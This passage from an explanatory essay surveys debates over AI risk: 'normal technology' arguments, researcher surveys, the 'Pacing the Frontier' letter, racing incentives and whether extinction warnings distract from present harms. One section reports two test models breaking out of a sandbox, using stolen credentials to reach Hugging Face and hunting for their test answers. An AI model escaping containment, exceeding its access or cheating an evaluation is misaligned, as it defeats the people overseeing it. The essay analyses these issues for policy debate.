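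Narayanan and Kapoor's second claim is that people should control AI by stopping capable systems from gaining power. People who expect superintelligence tend to think that a capable enough system is bound to gain power, so they try to give it the right goals instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a mind far above humanity's, because people will be using AI too, and they doubt that AI alone can far surpass people working with AI at most real tasks. If they are right, people could keep control without understanding a superhuman mind. Companies could audit systems before use, monitor them afterwards, limit their access to what each job needs, make their actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like those that stop trading when a stock market falls.

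Many of an AI system's faults show up before it gets important work. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and the robot ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owner would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor know that a cleverer system might behave well until it had power. They regard such deception as an engineering problem, and think defenders can catch it by looking inside the system and using other AI.

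They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research may be able to show whether it is. Similarly, when astronomers in early 2025 gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, it was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements could show which. They consider probabilities of AI catastrophe useless for policy, because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model from which to calculate them.

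They therefore recommend policies that build resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent and absorb damage from any source. Governments would protect hospitals and power grids from hackers, screen orders for dangerous biological materials, require companies to report failures, and fund research on risks. They oppose most attempts to confine powerful AI to a few companies or countries. They argue that the methods for building it are already widely known, and that concentrating AI would give great power to those who controlled it and leave everyone exposed to a single leak or flawed model.

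### The replies, and what 2026 has changed

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of these claims, including that adoption will be slow, that AI can be controlled without alignment, and that speculative risks deserve low priority. The last objection is only partly right, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want more research on such risks. But the asteroid comparison is awkward for anyone who wants to set the danger aside, because astronomers responded to a 2% chance by continuing to measure.

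The argument from slow adoption is weakest for uses of AI that don't have to wait for institutions such as hospitals to adopt it, such as a criminal using AI for an attack or an AI company using its newest model for its own research. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) also objects that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the point about criminals. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI really is normal. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), their reply, reports that he agreed with them about jobs, since American growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. But he thought AI's dangers were abnormal because even developers can't foresee them. They answered that their case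 on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and had never depended on slow adoption. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders made them a standard tool. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect a rough transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they admit that the American government is bad at the patient work that resilience requires.

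Progress in 2026 has not refuted their main thesis. They always allowed that AI methods might improve suddenly, and a proof of a famous theorem doesn't change how hospitals work. But one of their specific predictions looks weaker. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, yet the specialised AI forecasters that Alexander describes already do at least as well as the best humans. Matching people doesn't amount to meaningfully outperforming them, and the prediction also covered teams of people with simple software. Still, forecasting was one of only two examples they used to argue that human performance was already near the limit.

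They have also put more emphasis on the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. In 2025 they thought AI research would gradually become more automated, without any sudden moment of this kind. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, and that people should take that possibility seriously (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) lists the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the things society needs evidence about. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

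This condition matters because many of the people issuing warnings expect that kind of discontinuity. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about hospitals, factories and jobs for the next ten years, and Hinton could still be right about what happens if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

### Inside and outside the companies

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, often because it would speed up all the others. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

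The interviewees disagreed about how hard it would be to automate research. Most of those at the companies saw a fairly clear path in which models get very good at programming, then at running experiments, then at research as a whole. University researchers more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, and a company researcher expected the change to be gradual.

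People at the companies said they discussed these scenarios regularly and that their leaders encouraged it. One who had since left described watching arguments against rapid progress fail year after year. By contrast, a student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. Academics also remember the many times AI has disappointed its supporters.

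Company researchers may know something that outsiders don't. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected companies to release them. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders will be judging progress from older systems. But company researchers also have reasons to believe in rapid progress that are unrelated to the evidence. Some interviewees noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies need to impress investors. A researcher who joined a company because she expected AGI, and whose shares will be worth far more if it comes, is not neutral, even if she has seen more than outsiders have.

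The interviews can't show how much each of these influences matters. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. Ten of the 25 interviewees came through personal recommendations and contacts, including contacts from a training programme for alignment researchers. One person devised the categories, and an AI model sorted the transcripts into many of them. The interviews are more useful for learning what reasons people gave than for estimating how common each reason is.

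### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie compared how sure people were that the missiles would hit their targets. Those who produced the knowledge, such as guidance engineers, knew how many assumptions lay behind the published figures, and had doubts. People who were committed to the missile programme but did not do this work were much more confident. Those furthest from the work, including supporters of rival weapons such as bombers, had the most doubts. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the work therefore dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough.

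If his idea holds for AI, people who train and test the most capable models should be less sure of controlling them than engineers who build products with them. Some of Field's results fit this prediction. Respondents in industry, most of whom probably used AI methods that others had developed, agreed more than academics or safety researchers that future AIs will be tools and that people overstate the risks. But fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, and they were slightly less sure than academics that we could always turn an AI off.

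The interviews are consistent with MacKenzie's idea, even though the researchers closest to the newest models were the most confident about where AI was heading. They were confident that it would become powerful, whereas MacKenzie was writing about confidence that a technology will do what its makers promise. Being sure that next year's model will be far more capable can make a researcher doubt that she can control it.

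The trough also doesn't show who is right. Safety researchers could be placed at the near end, where people doubt because they know the details, or at the far end, where people doubt because they dislike the enterprise. Even placing them at the near end wouldn't prove them right, just as the guidance engineers' doubts did not prove that the missiles would miss.

Teresa reviews her X-ray software's mistakes every week, so she knows which tumours it tends to miss. The hospital managers bought it because of its published accuracy and trust it more than she does, while some patients would rather it not be used on their scans. But when Teresa asks a commercial AI model to write code, she knows about as much about its failures as the managers know about the X-ray software's.

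## Do researchers want AI development slowed?

We can't infer from researchers' p(doom) estimates how fast they want AI to progress. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5% chance may still want rapid progress so that AI can cure diseases, while someone who gives it 1% may want a slower pace so that schools and courts can keep up. A few surveys have included questions about speed, and in 2026 many people at the leading companies stated their views publicly.

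### What surveys have asked about speed

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked conference authors which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. These totals include about 5% who chose a much slower rate and about 16% who chose a much faster one.

In the same survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad long-run outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in that group, roughly 23% of all respondents saw that much danger and still preferred the current speed or a faster one.

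Respondents were far more united on safety research. 70% wanted society to give it more priority, which The Decoder described as a broad consensus. If safety research is falling behind, people can slow AI down or put more effort into safety. Researchers can more easily support putting more effort into safety, since it takes nothing away from their own work and might even fund some of it.

In 2024, the UCL team asked its respondents whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. According to Tech Brew, four in ten said it should not and 29% said it should. Someone who is happy with the present speed would also say no, so the result doesn't show how many want development slowed. Teresa would probably say no because her hospital can't check new software as fast as companies can produce it, but she might still be impatient for a better X-ray model.

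The newest and highest figure comes from November 2026, when Sandle reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle took this as a sign that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, which may well be true given what happened in the months before. But the total combines people who want a slower pace with people who want a halt, and "slowing" could mean anything from a few weeks' delay before each new model to a decade of waiting.

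The gap of 15 points or more between this majority and the 35% from 2023 also doesn't show that opinion has shifted by that much, because AI Impacts asked about AI progress in general and the newer result concerns the frontier. A researcher who uses small models to predict crop yields may want OpenAI to slow down and her own field to speed up. Surveys of different groups can also produce different results when nobody has changed their mind, as the conference audiences in Müller and Bostrom's early survey showed.

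### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, soon after a security breach involving OpenAI's models, staff at several AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that two of the models broke out of a closed test environment and found a previously unknown software flaw that let them reach the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing.

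Sam Altman said one security breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had led OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for its new abilities.

The statement's signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress, but see "a real risk" that AI's capabilities will grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They say society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and there is not yet a way to slow all frontier development together.

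Their one request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They don't list the tools, but a useful one would be a way to check how much computing power a rival is using for automated research without seeing its secrets. Nolan reports that companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at once, and that some experts have suggested an agreement like those on nuclear arms.

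The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not say what would justify a slowdown later, how long it should last or who would decide. They promise nothing on behalf of their own companies and do not use the word "extinction". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Some news coverage gave a different impression. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (ABC7, 2026), a CNN wire story, said in its opening summary that staff had urged the government to slow the pace of development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) was more accurate, explaining that the letter "is not a call to stop" and is meant to ensure that the option exists later. Asking for that option still suggests that the signatories think it may be needed.

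Signatories could add personal comments, which show how much people who back the same request can disagree. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to spread awareness that companies might need to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government. Jasjeet Sekhon of Google DeepMind looked forward to an "intelligence explosion" that would help cure diseases, provided that the tools for pacing the riskiest capabilities were ready first. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, warned that the plan would work only if it was international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

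### Hundreds of signatures, where there had been fifteen

Hardly anyone at these companies had signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published nine months earlier. The table compares the number of current staff who had signed it, as counted in the Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025), with the number who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the end of its first day. The second set of figures comes from a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved that evening (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

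| Company | Statement on Superintelligence, autumn 2025 | Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5 (Google DeepMind only) | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

None of the 15 who signed in 2025 were in their company's leadership. The Institute checked eight developers and found only one company head who had signed, Peng Zhang of the Chinese company Z.ai. In 2026, by contrast, the signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. There were 1,134 signatories on the first day, and by 19 September Pacing the Frontier listed 1,386, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

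Some of the difference must come from what each statement asked for. The 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions were met. Several of these companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so an employee who signed would have been asking the government to ban her own project. The 2026 statement asked only for research and preparation.

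It was also much safer to sign. Stan reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In an endorsement quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic pointed out that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. A junior researcher at Anthropic therefore risked very little by adding her name. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, chose to stay anonymous, so some people apparently still saw a risk in being identified.

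AI and the news about it had also changed in nine months. The Hugging Face breach gave staff a recent example of models doing damage that nobody had asked for. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still come as "a shock". The two lists can't show how much each of these causes contributed, but it would be wrong to treat the jump from 15 signatures to more than a thousand as a measure of growing fear.

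### Would any company slow down alone?

The signatories' argument depends on the claim that competition stops any company from slowing down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, also uses game theory to examine whether one party should start recursive self-improvement when another faces the same choice. He argues that people do not even have clear frameworks for thinking about how it would turn out.

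A made-up example shows how much depends on how a company values a disaster. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to start developing self-improving AI. Getting it first is worth 100 points to a company, and getting it second is worth 10. Staying level is worth 50, whether both start or both wait. If either company starts, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that ruins both. The table gives the average result for one of the companies.

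| The company | Its rival | If a disaster counts as 0 | If a disaster counts as −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Waits | 50 | 50 |
| Starts | Waits | 90 | −10 |
| Waits | Starts | 9 | −91 |
| Starts | Starts | 45 | −55 |

A company that counts disaster as 0, as it might count going bankrupt, should start whatever its rival does. If the rival waits, starting gets the company 90 instead of 50, and if the rival starts, it gets 45 instead of 9. The rival reasons the same way, so both start and get 45 each, when they would have got 50 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to wait would be worthless unless somebody could enforce it.

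If disaster counts as −1,000, each company should start only if it expects the other to start. Each therefore most needs good evidence of what its rival is doing. Tools for verifying a slowdown would be especially useful here, because two companies that fear disaster would have no reason to start if they could see each other waiting.

Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of the non-profit Resolution, thinks the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters, in a report The Jerusalem Post published as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The example supports him if we assume that a second company joining the race makes both hurry and raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 15%. Joining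 would then give the second company −107.5, worse than the −91 from holding back, so it should wait even though its rival has started.

A company can avoid this conclusion by assuming that it is more careful than its rivals, so the world is safer if it builds advanced AI first. One company may be right about this, but they can't all be, and each has an obvious motive to believe it.

Governments face a similar choice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". If he meant this literally, losing the race would be as bad as any disaster, and there would be no case for waiting. But someone who believes self-improving AI could escape everyone's control would see such a disaster as a loss for both countries, and so has reason to find out whether China would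 agree to wait.

### A resignation, and calls for a slower pace

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving. He no longer wanted to contribute to what he saw as a race between the two companies to build systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of "gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

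Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and did not resign, publicly agreed with Coxon. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to have one. Coxon's post had more than 110 million views by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and many people learned from the exchange that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

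Hubinger's estimate is far above the usual survey answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median probability of 5% that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, even when assuming rapid progress. Hubinger gave a probability of more than 10% to something much worse happening within ten years.

Other statements that month were less specific. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, wrote that if people build superintelligence before alignment is more reliable, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He didn't say how likely people are to build it that early. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high". Only Hubinger gave a date, so the three statements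 aren't estimates of the same thing.

Nanda was speaking in one of several videos that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, recorded with current and former staff of AI companies. The speakers insisted their fears were sincere, not marketing. They also said the companies celebrated employees who built new models more than those who urged caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded".

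Some of the people in charge of building the models also worried about the speed of development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote two days before Coxon's resignation that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Dean Ball, who had criticised the 2025 call for a prohibition as lacking detail and was by now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that AI agents might earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. He thought a real loss of control was possible if nobody acted.

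According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Amodei then published an essay calling on AI companies to improve frontier capabilities more slowly, and he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access of the kind its employees have. Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the same first step. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed the call.

This went further than the July statement because Amodei asked for a slower pace, not just for the means to slow down someday. But he and Altman started with inspection. Outside evaluators can discover whether a company is ignoring a danger, and they might one day confirm that it has slowed down. A company can still give them full access and keep improving its models as fast as before.

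Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models that September, although OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one. Irving summarized the companies' position as "don't speed up a lot". That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which withheld a finished model, but the position is ambiguous. If AI research is accelerating because AI does more of it, a company could improve its models faster than last year and still claim to be pacing itself because it could have gone even faster. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could make any slowdown unlikely.

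Other people want much more than pacing. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in training frontier models at a November conference panel. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban on training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state".

Hodak's objection is strong against a permanent, universal ban, because as chips and methods improve, enforcers would have to watch ever smaller groups with ever fewer computers. It is weaker against a temporary pause at a handful of companies whose data centres are too large to hide, since inspectors could monitor those sites without spying on the public. Hendrycks would still have to explain what should happen during the pause and what would allow it to end.

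### How representative are they?

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" chose to sign, so they are not a representative sample of any group. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, been away, disliked open letters or wanted something stronger. Of the first day's signatories, 47% worked at Anthropic, 29% at OpenAI, 17% at Google and about 5% at Meta.

These percentages describe the list of signatories, not the companies' workforces. Calculating the share of staff who signed would require knowing how many people at each company could reasonably have been expected to sign, which is hard to determine. Google and Meta employ tens of thousands of people who have nothing to do with frontier models. Dividing 191 by Google's entire workforce would make support look negligible, while dividing it by a small research team could make it look almost universal. The counts show that the concern extends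 well beyond a few dissidents, but not whether a majority at any company shares it.

The people who made the most alarming statements in September were an even more select group. Hubinger, Christiano and Ceron Uribe have all worked on alignment, which attracts people who already think AI could be very dangerous. Palisade exists to warn about such dangers, and presumably looked for people who had something to say about them. Their reasons deserve attention, but their estimates don't represent those of colleagues who work on making chatbots faster.

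The senior scientists are harder to explain in this way. Pachocki, Schulman and Meta's Shengjia Zhao run research that makes models more capable, and they did not get those jobs by worrying about extinction. Slower progress would mean less of the work they are best known for. When such people say they may need a way to slow down, their statement is better evidence than another warning from someone who has issued them for years, though the request they signed was also much milder.

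Company staff have seen things that outsiders haven't. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had produced a proof for a Millennium Prize Problem, which some employees must have known about earlier. In June, Anthropic had published research reporting that Claude was already writing most of the code added to the company's software. Employees who watched that happen would have had a better sense than most survey respondents of how soon AI might automate AI research.

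But this knowledge is mainly about how fast AI is advancing. Hubinger's 10% estimate also depends on whether governments will react in time and whether people could ever regain control of a system that escaped it. An engineer who has seen next year's model knows more about what it can do, but not necessarily more about those questions.

Staff also have money and careers at stake, which can lead them to support or oppose a slowdown. An employee with shares may not want her company to slow down alone, but she might be happier if every company slowed down together, since that would tend to preserve the leader's advantage. Some people dismissed Hubinger's post as fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion. That charge is less plausible for Coxon, who was leaving the company and publicly accusing it of behaving irresponsibly.

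If the most worried employees resign, a later survey of staff would show less concern even though nobody had been reassured. Other people never apply because they think the work is too dangerous, and those who think the danger is nonsense may find the atmosphere at Anthropic tiresome. A confidential survey of randomly chosen staff, with separate results for safety teams and everyone else, would be more informative than another open letter, but it would still leave out most of the people AI Impacts and UCL surveyed. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter was for employees of frontier AI companies, so Teresa, who had been ready to sign a letter asking for outside tests of the most powerful models, couldn't have signed it.

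## Do warnings of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that these warnings take attention, money or political effort away from the harm AI is already doing. This distraction argument applies whether or not the people who issue the warnings are sincere. On this view, Evan Hubinger could have meant everything he wrote in September 2026 and still have made it harder to address fraud or biased software.

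### The reply to the pause letter

The argument became prominent in late March 2023, when Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded to the letter calling for a six-month pause with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to help people identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds overshadowed these recommendations. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media flooding the internet, and power concentrating in a few hands.

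They also thought the warnings put the blame in the wrong place, because talking about AI as a mind that might turn on humanity makes the software seem responsible for what happens, rather than the companies that build it. They wanted laws requiring companies to label synthetic media, disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people AI already affects, including migrants at automated borders and workers traumatised by filtering chatbots' outputs. The proposed pause would have done little for these people, since it would not have taken any product off the market.

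Gebru and her co-authors traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to people who might live in the far future. If trillions of future lives count, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh almost any harm to people alive now. Mitchell objected more personally in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

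The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, so saying it ignored present harms is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil, agreed that misinformation, effects on work and safety were real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies". Some people who issue warnings do rank present harms lower. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton telling *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". The critics were therefore objecting to a view that some people hold, but Hinton can rank extinction first without taking anything away from work on bias.

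### What would count as distraction?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe the argument as a claim that talent, funding and attention are finite. They call the result "deferred justice", because fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with speculative dangers. Lawmakers' time is also limited, and the claim of scarcity needs separate evidence for each of these resources.

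If warnings of extinction draw on the public's limited attention, people who hear them should become less concerned about bias or fraud than similar people who don't, or newspapers should drop stories about present harms to cover extinction. If the warnings divert research money, some funders who would have paid for work on present harms should have paid for work on extinction instead, and some researchers should have changed topics to get that funding. If they take up lawmakers' time, a bill on deepfakes or discriminatory hiring software should have failed or been weakened because a committee spent the session on superintelligence.

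Growing concern about extinction does not by itself show that people are paying less attention to present harms. Suppose Teresa starts spending Thursday evenings reading about superintelligence. This distracts her from present harms if she would otherwise have been checking X-rays for tumours, but not if she would have been watching television.

### An experiment with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about public attention directly, in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards.

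Hoes and Gilardi had one group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT was used to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same for every topic. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, or how significant it would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings.

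| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

People who read about extinction took it somewhat more seriously, and in February they also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The only sign of distraction came in May, when readers of the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the larger June experiment, so it was probably due to chance. But half the May participants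 were British and all the June participants were American, so the effect could also be real in Britain and absent in the United States.

Regardless of what they had read, participants in June thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equally for impact, which is surprising if existential harm means the end of humanity.

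The experiment is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people less concerned about deepfakes. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of alarming coverage, since participants read five items once and then answered. They could also rate every risk highly, so they didn't have to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi included some ranking questions and a petition, but they judged the distraction argument on the separate ratings. A stricter test would give people $100 to divide among charities after reading the headlines.

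Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The critics of 2023 were mostly worried about institutions such as foundations, which can't spend the same money on two risks even if people can worry about both.

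### Where the money and the researchers went

Funding for AI safety has grown rapidly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In September 2026 the foundation expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice.

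The largest comparable pledge for present harms is much smaller. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years on work in democracy, education, culture, jobs and security. That averages $100 million a year, about one eighteenth of what Manifund's funders expect to spend in 2026. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, reported in May 2026 that the first grants totalled $18 million.

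The comparison is rough, because other donors also pay for work on present harms, and the two categories overlap. For example, Manifund lists the OpenAI Foundation as an AI safety funder, but the foundation is also concerned with how AI affects young people. Still, these figures make it clear that work on extreme risks has plenty of wealthy donors.

A large funding gap doesn't show that one side took money from the other. Most of Coefficient Giving's funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and the organisation grew partly out of GiveWell, which recommends charities that help the world's poorest people. Without its concern about superintelligence, it might have spent more on mosquito nets, but there is little reason to think it would have funded audits of hiring software. In 2026 it was also increasing its spending on global health and farm animals.

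Foundations kept funding work on present harms after the warnings of 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. Ford later joined Humanity AI. Funding for work on present harms and funding for work on extinction risk both grew, and they seem to have come mostly from different people.

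Competition is more likely over donors who haven't chosen a cause yet. Coefficient Giving says it is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropic money. Someone newly rich from AI shares may well be deciding whether to make a first large gift to preventing extinction or to preventing discrimination. A louder extinction debate could then reduce donations to work on present harms without anyone's existing grant being cut.

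The best evidence on research comes from Silva and Serena Oduro, who used AI models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213, or from 4.6% to 6.0%. Safety papers overtook ethics papers, but the share of papers on ethics still grew a little.

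The evidence from mainstream machine-learning and language conferences is less reassuring. Silva reports that the ethics share there fell to 4.2%. This could be a sign of crowding out, but the share would also fall if ethics research grew slowly while a new subject grew quickly. Nobody knows how many ethics papers those conferences would have accepted without the warnings.

Nearly three quarters of these safety papers were about interpretability (finding out how models work inside), red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Much of this work applies to ordinary chatbots, so not all of the safety papers can be counted as work on extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

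Silva's stronger complaint is about which harms the word "safety" covers. About 11% of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract named Black communities. The study's definitions explain part of this difference, because they normally placed papers on social bias under ethics. Silva therefore also examined the language of 254 papers about race, whichever category they were in, and found only three that described racial harm in terms of safety. Some of the others showed that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, work badly for speakers of African American English.

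This supports a narrower version of the distraction argument. If money and prestige go to work labelled "safety", researchers who study harms outside that label may lose out even if nobody cuts their budget. Roytburg and Miller studied 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. With so little collaboration between the fields, they probably compete less for established researchers than for newcomers, such as doctoral students who care about both and notice which has more funding.

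### What lawmakers did with their time

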